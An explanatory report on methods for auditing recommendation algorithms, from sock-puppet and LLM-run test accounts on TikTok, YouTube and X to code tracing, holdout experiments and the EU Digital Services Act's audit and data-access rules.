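| Scraping | The search term, starting video, place or date | A browser with no history | The ranked list | Lists for different terms, places or dates |
| Sock puppets | One trait or habit of the account | The rest of the account's set-up | Each account's recommendations | Accounts that differ in that trait, and identical accounts |
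| Data donation | Whatever already differs between users | Nothing | What people saw and often what they did | Different kinds of user, or one user over time |
| Extension that alters the feed | The order of posts, at random | The platform and the way of choosing users | The feed and survey answers | Users with altered and normal feeds |

Scraping can show how a platform ranks items for a visitor with no history on it. The most common mistake is to assume that everyone else sees the same ranking. If the platform blocks some requests, the results collected may also not be typical.

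Auditors can use sock puppets to test whether a ranking responds to a particular trait or habit, since they control both. But a test account may fail to convey the trait. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes a pilot in which accounts passively watched many election videos from one political side, but this didn't produce meaningful political personalisation. Researchers who stopped there could have concluded that TikTok ignores users' politics, when the accounts hadn't shown their politics clearly enough. The team therefore changed how it trained the accounts, then checked whether each of the 25 got recommendations matching its intended politics.

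Even accounts that pass such a check are simpler than people. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok's advertising to minors, gave each account a single interest, though real teenagers have several. The accounts were also new, and a platform may treat them differently from accounts with years of history. The audit covered four topics in one location over ten days, and people had to monitor the accounts throughout. Bans can shrink a study further, as happened early in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026). If a platform bans accounts with one kind of behaviour more often, the remaining accounts no longer make a fair comparison.

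Researchers can avoid bans by testing a recommender they run themselves. *Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with films and toys, but its results don't show how the recommenders at TikTok or X would behave.

Data donation is the best outside method for finding out what real people saw. Its typical error comes from who volunteers. Suppose 5% of users have a harmful feed, and they are half as likely as other users to donate their data. Then only about 2.6% of donors will have a harmful feed, and recruiting ten times as many volunteers in the same way won't correct the figure.

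Donated records also reflect both the ranking and the user's own choices. To separate the two, the counterfactual bots on YouTube started from real users' histories and then followed fixed rules. Auditors can combine methods this way, using donated data to find out what users are shown and test accounts to find out why.

### Kyrgyz and Russian on YouTube

Algorithm audits mostly investigate Western concerns in Western countries, according to *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own audit began with parents in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan's capital, who believed YouTube was teaching their children to prefer Russian to Kyrgyz. In about eight months of earlier fieldwork with 15 families, 70 of the 74 videos researchers saw children watching were in Russian. YouTube's recommendations might have caused this, but so might the children's own choices or a shortage of videos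 in Kyrgyz.

The test users were automated Firefox browsers, set to Kyrgyz and running on machines in Kyrgyzstan. They didn't use Google accounts to tell YouTube their age. The researchers used each browser only once, so that no history carried over between trials. They collected the videos that YouTube showed on the homepage, in the search results and in the sidebar beside a video, as well as the video that played automatically afterwards.

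The audit had three parts:

1. For the homepage test, 232 browsers in Bishkek and 232 in the village of Kochkor opened YouTube and saved the top six videos. Native Russian speakers make up 23.2% of Bishkek's population but only 0.06% of the population around Kochkor.
2. For the search test, the team took 59 popular search terms linked to children's interests and 85 linked to adults', translated them into both languages, and saved the top ten results for each search.
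3. For the browsing test, each browser watched ten videos for about five minutes each. The videos were for children or adults, and in Kyrgyz or Russian. The browser then took eight random steps, either clicking a recommendation or returning to the homepage, and saved the top six recommendations at each step. Each of the four types had 41 to 47 usable trials.

The experiments produced 10,741 different videos. No publicly available software could reliably identify spoken Kyrgyz, so two students labelled the languages in each video and a third settled disagreements. At the reported rate of nine cents a video, paying the first two students would have cost about $1,900.

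On the homepage, new users in Bishkek got about as many Russian videos as Kyrgyz ones. The results in Kochkor were similar, with a slight lean towards Russian that just missed statistical significance. YouTube therefore didn't seem to adjust for how few people around Kochkor speak Russian as a first language.

The search test gave clearer results, which the researchers report as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a 40% share to 50%, and one of 0.12 would cut it to about 7%. Compared with adults' search terms, children's terms had an odds ratio of 1.51 for Russian videos and 0.12 for Kyrgyz ones, with equal numbers of searches in each language. For terms that are the same in both languages, such as the Cyrillic spelling of "TikTok", the odds of a Russian video were 4.81 times those of a Kyrgyz one.

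In the browsing test, the browsers that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults got mostly Kyrgyz recommendations at all eight steps. Those that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos got mostly Kyrgyz at the first step, but by the eighth they were more likely to get English videos or videos without words. The browsers clicked at random, whereas a child who likes Kyrgyz cartoons would probably choose more of them, so the test may exaggerate this drift. But the browsers that had watched videos for adults also clicked at random, and their recommendations didn't drift, so random clicking can't fully explain it.

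The evidence that YouTube offers children too little Kyrgyz is stronger than the evidence that it pushes Russian on them. In the browsing test, English and wordless videos overtook Kyrgyz ones. Russian videos dominated when the browser had already played Russian children's videos or when the search term was ambiguous.

The audit also lacks a baseline ranking, so it measures exposure better than amplification. Escher and colleagues found more than 1,300 hours of children's videos on two Kyrgyz channels, enough for an hour a day for almost four years, so YouTube evidently didn't run out of Kyrgyz videos to recommend. Kyrgyz could still make up a small share of the children's videos available in the country, or of the popular ones. The researchers accept that either might explain the result, and argue that the effect on children matters whatever the cause.

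They also tested a remedy in which some browsers played ten Kyrgyz videos for adults, paused for five minutes and then played ten Kyrgyz children's videos, as if a parent had handed over a phone. Kyrgyz recommendations then stayed ahead of Russian and English ones at all eight steps. These browsers had a longer and more mixed history, so it is hard to say whether the length or the mix made the difference, but families can try sharing a device without YouTube's help.

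When the team repeated the audit in Algeria, it expected recommendations in French, but YouTube mostly recommended recitations of the Quran. The researchers couldn't interpret this without knowing what worried people there. Labeling videos by language would have been of little use if Algerian parents were worried about something else.

### Test accounts run by language models

Test accounts that click at random imitate people only crudely. In their audit of X, Morosini and colleagues instead used a language model, GPT-4o, to choose each account's actions. They tested whether X responded to a user's displayed age, gender or location, and measured how its ranked "For You" feed differed from its newest-first "Following" feed.

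The researchers gave each of the 14 characters an age, gender, race, home city and education drawn mainly from census figures, and one of the nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center. They prompted GPT-4o to imagine being this person and included Pew's description of that political type. For each post, the model received the text, the author and the numbers of likes, reposts and replies. It then chose whether to like the post, follow the author, read the replies or ignore the post.

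X was the only platform tested. The accounts ran from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. They had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes each, split equally between the two feeds. Of the 1,120 planned accounts, 826 got through sign-up, which left about 15 per character in each condition instead of 20. Half of those 826 were active for 12 days or fewer. The researchers found no sign that accounts in one condition dropped out sooner than those in another.

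| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Change in For You feed | Change for left-leaning characters | Change for right-leaning characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (not significant) | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |

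These are relative changes, so the 39.2% rise in toxic posts means about 5.4 in every 100 posts instead of 3.9. The last two columns compare only eight left-leaning characters with six right-leaning ones, so the gap between them depends heavily on which characters the researchers happened to draw.

The baseline also has a weakness, because the Following feed reflects X's suggestions and GPT-4o's choices more than the habits of people who have used X for years. GPT-4o picked its first accounts to follow from those X suggested at sign-up. After that, it followed an author only 13 times in the whole experiment.

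Morosini and colleagues didn't compare their agents' behaviour with that of real users. They argue that the agents need only behave consistently, and realistically enough to trigger personalisation. Judging by their published counts, the agents behaved quite unlike people. They opened the replies to 57.1% of posts and liked 5.8%, whereas by Narayanan's figures people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms. The time an agent spent on a post also depended on GPT-4o's response time, not on interest.

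Still, the agents' figures for right-leaning and left-leaning posts are fairly close to the +20% and +3% that volunteers' browsers recorded in the 2023 experiment on X, even though X had more than a year in between to change its ranking. This similarity makes the finding about right-leaning posts more credible, but it doesn't test the agents' behaviour.

The researchers don't report what the audit cost. It involved more than 243,000 decisions by GPT-4o, and more than a quarter of the planned accounts never ran. The researchers had a law clinic check that their approach was legal. To limit the effect on other users, they didn't let the agents post anything.

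In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked their agents against only two real people. They recorded 1,719 video views, trained a model on most of them, and tested how well it predicted viewing times in later sessions. For one user, whose average view lasted 7.8 seconds, the predictions were off by 5.1 seconds on average, compared with 6.7 for a language model without the training. For the other, both models were off by about 19 seconds, although training reduced the error relative to the length of each view. Giving the model a written portrait of the first user, based on an interview, barely improved its predictions.

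Zhao and colleagues then ran the agents on three Chinese video services. After 800 videos on one of them, Bilibili, the variety of recommended categories had fallen by 20% for the first agent and 40% for the second. There was no control account that watched videos at random, so we can't tell how much of this narrowing came from the agents' behaviour.

Using a language model also introduces an error that a simple script doesn't have, because the model determines how the simulated person behaves. If GPT-4o's simulated conservative reads more angry replies than real conservatives do, X may show the account angrier posts, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that real conservatives see the same. Adding accounts doesn't help, since every copy of the character has the same error. The error matters less when the auditor compares copies of one character that display different ages, because much of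 it affects the copies equally and cancels out.

A script that clicks at random behaves less like a person than a test account run by a language model, but anyone can read the script and run it again. An auditor who relies on a company's language model may not be able to repeat the test if the company changes or withdraws the model.

### When the company knows the test

If a regulator announces that it will measure the share of harmful recommendations in the same way every year, companies can prepare and the public can compare results. But companies then have a reason to improve the measured number, which they can sometimes do without reducing the harm. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies when such a number can still guarantee that harm is low.

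In their model, the same harmful content can exist in several equivalent versions, and an automatic detector scores each version from 0 to 1. The audit's result is an average:

measured score = sum over all versions of (share of exposure × detector score)

Suppose 20% of recommendations are harmful, and the detector gives one version of the harmful content 0.9, another version 0.1, and everything else 0. The average score is 0.18 if users see only the high-scoring version and 0.02 if they see only the low-scoring one, although a fifth of their recommendations are harmful in both cases. A team could end up with the lower score without planning to, by trying several rankings and launching the one with the best safety score.

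Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to group equivalent versions and give each one the highest score in its group. Both harmful versions then count as 0.9, and the measured score is 0.18 whichever one users see. This makes it possible to certify an upper limit on harm:

true harmful share ≤ (corrected score ÷ α) + η

To find α, the auditor takes the corrected score of each harmful group and picks the lowest. The other term, η, is the largest share of exposure for which the auditor's labels could be wrong. In the example, α is 0.9 and η is 0, so the limit is 0.18 ÷ 0.9 = 20%, which is exactly the true share. The limit holds for any mix of the listed versions that the company chooses to show, provided that several assumptions are true:

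- The auditor has published which versions are equivalent, and the company can neither add versions outside this list nor bargain over it.
- The detector gives a fairly high score to at least one version in every harmful group. If α were 0.05, a corrected score of 0.20 would produce a limit of 400%, which is useless.
- The versions in a group are equally harmful and correctly labelled, or the auditor has an error limit that holds for every version. A low average error rate isn't enough, because most of the exposure could go to the few mislabelled versions.
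- The auditor knows the true exposure, and nobody has tampered with the detector or the labels.

The limit can be loose even when these conditions hold. With a corrected score of 0.20, an α of 0.9 and an η of 0.18, the auditor could certify only that at most about 40% of exposure was harmful.

Burnat and Davidson tested the idea on 500 invented catalogues, with a simulated company that maximised its own benefit while keeping its score at or below 0.20. Everything the company showed was harmful under the ordinary score, compared with an average of 11.6% under the corrected score. The researchers gave every harmful item a low-scoring version that was slightly more profitable, so the simulation shows how badly an announced metric can fail, but it doesn't measure how often real metrics fail.

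The certificate also applies to each item separately, so it does not protect against rabbit holes. An outside auditor could rarely use it without the platform's help, because the formula requires the platform's actual exposure figures, and test accounts and volunteers provide only samples of what users see.

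## Auditing from the inside: code, models and internal experiments

There are several kinds of inside access to a platform, and each answers a different question. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether paying for a blue checkmark on X brings an author more readers:

| Access | What the auditor can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether the ranking uses the checkmark at all | How much it counts |
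| Production settings | Which parts of the code are switched on, and the hand-set numbers they use | What a trained model does with the checkmark |
| Trained model | How a post's score changes when only the checkmark changes | How many more people see the post |
| Logs | How many people saw posts by paying and non-paying authors | Whether the checkmark caused the gap, since paying authors may write different posts |
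| Live experiment | How reach changes when the checkmark stops counting for randomly chosen authors | Effects that take longer than the experiment |

### Tracing X's code backwards

Very few auditors have read a platform's code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which, an audit of news apps, had inspected source code. In November 2026 they published an audit of the ranking code that X first released in 2023 and updated in September 2025. They did not study the separate, rewritten system that X released in January 2026, partly because X's help pages still pointed to the older code.

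That code has about 615,000 lines spread over dozens of services. Bekavac and Mayer started at the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it, until the trail ended or left the published code. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help trace references between files, then checked every claim against the code themselves. They also checked whether the feed's code still called each component, because a release can contain old code that no longer runs.

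They sorted the components into four tiers:

| Tier | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its numbers | The formula that converts an author's reputation to a score from 0 to 100 |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the numbers in use | The reduction for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, which is 0.75 in the code but which X can override |
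| III. Interface only | A request to another service, and the kind of answer it returns | The labels that Grok attaches to posts |
| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which can get extra routes into feeds |

To show how the tiers work in practice, they followed one reply by a paying, verified author as the system considered it for a viewer who doesn't follow that author:

1. A service finds the reply by merging posts from about 35 sources. Unpublished settings determine which sources run and how many posts each supplies (tier II), and several sources search indexes that X hasn't released (tier III).
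2. Filters check that the reply is less than 48 hours old, isn't a duplicate and hasn't already appeared in the viewer's feed. The code contains these rules in full (tier I).
3. Other services supply the author's checkmark status, a score for how well the post matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels (tier III).
4. A model called Navi predicts 15 kinds of engagement, using inputs that include the checkmark (tier III). The system combines the predictions in a weighted sum. It then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 56.25% of it. The weights and both reductions are in tier II.
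5. If X has switched them on, four more filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. An auditor can read the filters but not how Grok chose the labels.
6. The system assembles the feed, adding advertisements and about twenty other modules at fixed positions (tier I). One of these, a video carousel, depends on a product whose code is missing (tier IV).

An auditor can fully read only the steps that set an age limit and the positions of some modules. The reply's rank depends almost entirely on the fourth step, which an auditor can't reproduce.

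The checkmark is also a clear example of a learned rule replacing a hand-written one. In March 2023 anyone could read the numbers by which Twitter multiplied paying authors' scores. By 2025 those multipliers were gone, and the checkmark was one of the inputs to Navi. Nobody can tell from the code whether it now has a large effect on ranking or none.

### What was missing, and what only looked missing

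Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where running code depended on something X had not released:

- **Scoring:** the Navi model; Phoenix, an alternative model that is off by default; the services that calculate interest similarity; and the data and settings behind authors' reputation scores.
- **Grok's labels:** the model and prompts that produce them; their definitions; and the key to its topic categories.
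- **X's own selections:** the source of the evergreen list; the process that fills a similar index of videos; the source of the Gold, Gray and Legacy verification flags; and the video product behind the carousel.
- **Settings:** the live values of 30 score weights; and the switches for Grok's labels, Phoenix, the evergreen channels and some logging.

Ten of the 13 are in the two least inspectable tiers. The 30 score weights are in tier II, and all of them are zero in the published code. This would give every post a score of zero, so X must have supplied the actual weights while the system was running. An auditor could see which actions the models predicted, but not how X weighted them.

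The definitions matter because a label's name is weak evidence of what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer point to files that someone had posted online from Meta's AI agent Muse. The agent received a list of blocked web addresses named "safety blocklist", which included the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press.

Another 36 references were to settings that the 2025 release didn't define, but these weren't missing parts of the current feed, because the code that read them was left over from 2023 and no longer used. X had defined all of these settings in its July 2023 version. They included filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and a rule that helped verified authors reach people who didn't follow them. An auditor who hadn't checked whether the code ran could have accused X of things it had stopped doing.

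Code can run without affecting the feed. Grok can label a post's politics as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label doesn't affect recommendations, and nothing in the release contradicts that. But the code can also record how many posts with each label a particular viewer received. This feature is off by default, and the auditors couldn't tell whether X had switched it on or what X did with any counts.

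Anyone can check the audit against an archived copy of the published code. It is strong evidence about that code but much weaker evidence about the live feed. In 2023 Elon Musk said X would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but this repository has had only two substantial updates since its first release.

### Switching parts off and running the system again

Bekavac and Mayer suggest measuring how much the checkmark counts by asking X for the scores of matched posts with and without it.

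Changing one thing at a time can mislead an auditor when parts of a system do the same job. Suppose two candidate generators both fetch a post. If the auditor switches off either one, the other still fetches the post, so neither seems to matter, even though the post disappears when both are off.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FunnelAudit*, deal with this by testing each part while others are off. To judge one part, they look for the smallest set of other parts that they can switch off without changing the result, but after which switching off the part in question does change it. They then calculate:

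responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + number of other parts switched off)

A part that changes the outcome by itself scores 1. Each of the two generators above scores 1/2, because its effect appears only when the other is off.

Their main example comes from a recommender they built using MovieLens, a public set of film ratings. Its nine retrieval routes each suggest up to 200 films. A merging step combines the suggestions and keeps 200, and a ranking model then shows the ten it ranks highest. Seven of the nine routes suggested *Mary Poppins* for one user, but the model ranked it 15th, so the user didn't see it.

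Li and colleagues asked whether a route called SimpleX-I2I, one of the two that hadn't suggested *Mary Poppins*, was partly responsible. When they switched off only that route, the film stayed 15th. When they switched off three other routes instead, it was still missing from the top ten. When they switched off all four, it came sixth.

The merging step explains this odd result. Each route gives every film it suggests points equal to the route's weight divided by the sum of 60 and the film's rank. SimpleX-I2I gave points to some competing films but none to *Mary Poppins*. With the three other routes off, those points kept *Mary Poppins* out of the 200 films that reached the ranking model. SimpleX-I2I therefore gets a responsibility of 1/4.

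The auditor has to rerun the merging and ranking steps after every change, because reusing the old merged list would mean testing a system that never existed.

The researchers examined 258,809 cases from data on films, beauty products and an online shop, using three merging rules. In each case, they asked why an item that a user went on to choose or rate well had or hadn't appeared in the top ten. Depending on the data and the rule, 4.24% to 16.24% of cases had at least one responsible part. Testing one part at a time found only 0.36% to 7.45% of the responsible parts.

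Every item that appeared in the top ten had a responsible part, as expected, since switching off all the routes removes every item. Among items that didn't appear, only 2.44% to 10.20% had a responsible part. For the rest, no combination of switches would have put the item in the top ten, so the cause was something the test didn't cover, such as the ranking model.

The merging rule also affected why items were left out more than whether they appeared. Any two of the three rules disagreed in at most 2.39% of cases about whether an item appeared. But when both left an item out, the sets of routes identified as responsible differed by 21% to 54%. An outsider who builds a close copy of a platform's feed could therefore still blame the wrong parts of the system for an omission.

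These figures come from rebuilt systems, so they can't show how often redundancy hides causes on a real platform. The method would also be hard to scale. Nine routes have 512 combinations of on and off, but 35 sources like those in X's code would have about 34 billion for each request. Testing 128 random combinations for each part found 71% to 94% of the responsible parts, but with nine routes, the other eight have only 256 combinations to test.

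A responsibility of 1/4 also doesn't mean that removing the route would have helped this user. Someone who wants to fix the feed needs to know what one change would do to the current system. The conditional test is more useful when a company defends a component by showing that removing it changes nothing.

### Whether a user could steer the feed

An auditor can also leave the system alone and change what the user does. Reachability measures how far a user could steer towards an item:

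reachability = the highest chance of getting the item that the user could produce by changing their own behaviour

*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone whose feed is mostly cat videos. A backward-looking test checks whether the feed would be more varied now if this person had rated cat videos badly. If so, the narrow feed doesn't show that the person lacked control. A forward-looking test checks whether the feed changes when the person starts engaging with dog videos. If it still shows only cats, the system isn't responding to what they do.

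A system can be unable to recommend some items to any user. Suppose it scores items with embeddings of two numbers, as in the earlier example of Ana and Ben, and always recommends the item with the highest score, even if the user has seen it before. Three items have the numbers (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). For a user with positive numbers a and b, their scores are a, b and 0.4 × (a + b). The larger of a and b is always at least half their sum, so the third item never has the highest score. If every user's numbers are positive, the system can't recommend that item to anyone, whatever they watch. An auditor with the items' embeddings could work this out without observing any users.

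*Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (2021) describes the measure as an upper bound on what a person could discover. A low result is therefore more informative than a high one, because if even the best possible behaviour can't bring up an item, the obstacle is in the model. When the result is high, the user might still have to rate five videos in exactly the right way to see the item, which few people would do by accident.

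Sharma and colleagues tested two small recommenders on MovieLens data. Users could steer their recommendations further when they could change five rounds of ratings instead of one, but other people's ratings could also disturb those recommendations more. A simple embedding model was easier for users to steer, and for others to disturb, than a neural network that processes ratings in order. A platform that makes its feed more responsive may therefore make it easier to manipulate, though two models and one dataset are weak evidence for a general rule.

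The researchers also compared levels of access. They could calculate how each rating would change the recommendations when they had the model's internals, but with only black-box access they had to alter ratings slightly and watch the output. The black-box method still increased users' chances of reaching items, but by less, so an outside audit may underestimate how much control users have.

The same idea can test a platform's controls. In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) picked pairs of MovieLens users and tried to make one user's top ten resemble the other's. They compared genre and decade filters alone with the same filters plus plain-language requests. In a separate study of 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, such requests improved users' satisfaction and sense of control without reducing engagement.

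### Reading what a model has learned

The tests so far run the model without examining its internal numbers. Researchers have recently tried to turn those numbers into descriptions that people can understand. They mostly use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rewrites an embedding as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a long list. For example, a shopper's embedding might become 0.7 × "dog lover" + 0.3 × "new parent".

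Researchers first used sparse autoencoders on language models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (Klenitskiy and Gusev, 2025) applied one to a transformer-based recommender. The patterns it found were easier to interpret than the model's original internal values, and adjusting them changed the recommendations. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) used the technique to study a recommender's bias towards popular items.

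In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026), Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues at Amazon have gone furthest in checking whether the patterns are real. They invented 100,000 shoppers, gave each two to six of 75 known habits, and had a language model write their purchase histories. They then trained a recommender on the purchases and tried to recover the habits from its embeddings.

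The autoencoder found 73 of the 75 habits but was less good at estimating how strongly a particular shopper had each one. On that task it scored 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.78 is the best possible score for any method of its general type. An auditor could therefore trust it more to list what a model has learned about its users than to describe any one user.

Nobody knows the true patterns in real data, so the researchers tested whether the recovered ones were useful. A language model looked at users who showed each pattern strongly, then named the pattern. The researchers then searched purchase records from about 5,000 Americans for people who had recently moved house or become parents. The top of the resulting lists contained 5.3 times as many of these people as a random selection would. On film ratings, the method ranked users no better than ordinary clustering, though it missed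 fewer of the relevant people.

This could help auditors look for proxies that nobody listed. If one of the patterns closely followed users' sex, an auditor could remove it and see whether job ads reached a different audience. Without that test, the auditor would know only that the information was available to the ranking, not that the ranking used it. Even with one pattern removed, the same information might remain spread across several others.

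Kozaczuk and colleagues cite a criticism of the technique from research on language models, where autoencoders with randomly chosen patterns did as well as trained ones. In their own tests on synthetic data, the random version did as well only when the list of patterns was very long compared with the embedding. They also warn that searchable embeddings make it easier to infer sensitive facts, such as a recent birth, about people who never disclosed them.

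These results come from invented or public data, not from audits of a live feed. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) still describes the internal representations of even the older, simpler embedding models as "largely opaque".

### Holding some users back

A company can run a holdout experiment to find out how a ranking affects people. It keeps a random group of users on an older version or without some feature. TikTok did this when it left 10% of its US users on its old algorithm.

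*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Netflix with 8,559,252 subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, one group kept the existing recommender while the other got every improvement Netflix released. By the end, the improvements had raised viewing time by 0.37% and the number of different titles people played by 1.2%.

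They had also moved recommendations away from the most popular 5% of titles, mainly towards moderately popular ones. Concentration, measured as the sum of the squares of all titles' shares, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. This measure is 0.5 if two titles split everything equally and 0.1 if ten do. The least popular half of the catalogue hardly benefited.

This result can be consistent with the simulations in which feedback loops concentrated everyone's choices on fewer items, because the baselines differ. Netflix compared a newer recommender with one up to two months older, not with having no recommender. It tested many changes together, so the experiment can't show which of them spread out the viewing. All the researchers worked for Netflix, but the random assignment and large groups make the direction of the effect hard to doubt.

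Most tests are much shorter. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with staff from 15 online platforms. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and an earlier survey of 13 organisations found that most experiments lasted two weeks or less.

Participants thought that short tests usually show the correct direction of an effect. At Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months in 95% of 200 experiments. But the participants named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions, and these are among the changes an auditor of harm cares about most.

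For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the ranking terms that held back low-quality posts. The terms against clickbait and pages full of ads mattered most. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube found a similar reversal when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy". Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

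An auditor who saw only the first month of Facebook's experiment could have concluded that users preferred the feed without protections. Even the two-year result measures only activity, so it doesn't show whether users were better or worse off.

Long holdouts also become harder to interpret as a company keeps changing one of the versions. If it adds ten features over two years, the final comparison shows only their combined effect, so the benefits of nine can hide the harm from one. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

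Detailed logs help because they record the steps between a change and its effect. In the bedtime experiment, Luo and colleagues tracked users for two months and used the logs to check both whether users' feeds had changed and how long they watched.

### Trade secrets and spammers

Companies withhold all this mainly because competitors could copy a ranking system if they saw how it works, and spammers could evade a filter if they knew its exact threshold. Bekavac and Mayer accept that these reasons explain some of the gaps in X's release, but add that outsiders can't judge whether any particular omission is justified because they can't see what X left out.

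They propose that X disclose four things:

- Grok's prompts, what X trained it to do, and how accurate it is for each label
- the live values of the settings, including the 30 score weights and the switch for Grok's labels
- a list of which code actually runs
- new versions of the code whenever the live system changes

The last two would help spammers very little but auditors a good deal, since the September 2025 update changed more than 68,000 lines at once without showing when each change had gone live. X has also weakened the case for keeping score weights secret by publishing those of its newer system in August 2026.

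The objection about spam is strongest for the prompts, because a spammer who knew what Grok looks for could word posts to avoid detection. X could show the prompts to approved auditors without publishing them, and European law already gives some researchers a way to get this kind of data. Or X could publish only test results, such as how often Grok wrongly labels ordinary posts as spam. Auditors would then have to trust the company's tests, unless they could choose the test posts themselves.

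An auditor who has the prompts and the model might still be unable to check a past decision, because a language model can label the same post differently on a second run. In the 2025 code, the system stores Grok's labels for each post and reuses them, so an auditor who wants to know why a post disappeared also needs the stored label.

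## Audits and data access required by law

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the European Union adopted in October 2022, gives some researchers a way to get such data. Its strictest duties apply only to very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must look for harms in their own systems, reduce them, pay for an audit of this work and publish the results.

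### The duties, article by article

Article 27 also requires smaller platforms to set out the main parameters of their ranking "in plain and intelligible language" (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). US regulators demanded much the same of airline booking systems in 1984. But if a platform with a learned ranking explains that it predicts how long people will watch, a parent still can't tell what a 14-year-old will see. Budzinski and Karg (2022) warned in *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act* that such transparency rules could remain "a paper tiger".

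The other articles apply to very large platforms:

- **Article 34** makes them assess the risks their services create for minors, public health, elections and fundamental rights, among other things. They have to consider how the design of their recommender contributes.
- **Article 35** makes them reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.
- **Article 37** makes them undergo an independent audit at least once a year.
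- **Article 38** makes them offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. A list of the most popular videos would qualify. The platform doesn't have to make it the default, so people who never open the settings keep the personalised feed.
- **Article 40** makes them give data to regulators and researchers.

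Under Article 42, platforms must publish their risk assessments, audit reports and replies to the auditors within three months of receiving each audit report. They can remove confidential passages from the public version but must send regulators the full text and explain the cuts, according to the law's final text from the Council of the EU.

### Getting the data

Article 40 provides three kinds of access. Regulators can make a platform explain the design and logic of its recommender. Vetted researchers can get non-public data they need to study systemic risks. Other researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can get data already public on the platform, in real time where technically possible.

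Researchers who want non-public data apply to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which for TikTok, Meta and X is Ireland. They can also apply through the regulator in their own country, which makes a first assessment, but the platform's home regulator makes the final decision.

Vetted access began on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. A year later, Bekavac and Mayer wrote that data requests under the DSA were becoming more common, but they described using such requests to examine ranking code as a future opportunity. Their own audit used code that X had chosen to publish. Article 40 neither mentions source code nor excludes it, so the first researchers to ask for a platform's unpublished code may have to argue that they are entitled to it.

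Platforms have resisted even the easier kind of access, which is to public data. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against very large platforms, fined X €120 million on three grounds. One was that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data, partly through terms of service that banned scraping. The others were the blue checkmark, which the Commission considered deceptive because anyone could buy it, and a record of advertisements that was hard to search. In October 2025 the Commission had also preliminarily found that researchers' access to public data at TikTok did not work properly.

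### An auditor that the platform chooses

The platform pays for its yearly audit, chooses the auditor and signs the contract. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets rules meant to keep the auditor independent. The platform can't hire a firm that has helped it comply with the Digital Services Act (DSA), and it mustn't influence the auditor's methods or conclusions. It has to give the auditor the necessary data, access to test environments and staff who can explain the systems. Outside researchers usually get much less access than this.

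The auditor must reach "reasonable" assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence that the audit hasn't missed an error or omission. The auditor's conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

The auditor bases the audit criteria on the benchmarks that the platform uses to check its own compliance. If a benchmark allows no more than two sad videos in a row, for example, a feed that is two-thirds sad can still meet it. Under the regulation, if the platform meets its benchmark but the auditor has remarks about the benchmark itself, the auditor should conclude "positive with comments", which is still a pass.

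In explaining the audit rules, the European Commission predicted that publishing the reports would bring a "step-change" in transparency and accountability. According to Bekavac and Mayer, Anna-Katharina Meßmer and Martin Degeling warned that a lack of concrete methods could encourage "audit-washing", in which a company uses an audit to make its practices look acceptable.

They propose translating each broad category of risk into a specific scenario that an auditor can test. For minors' mental health, one scenario might be that 16-year-olds who watch weight-loss videos to the end soon get a feed consisting mostly of such videos. The auditor could then compare randomly chosen accounts with and without the platform's safeguard. Suppose 30% of the unprotected accounts end up with such a feed, and the platform says its safeguard halves that share. With about 120 accounts in each group, the auditor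 would have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction at the usual 5% significance level.

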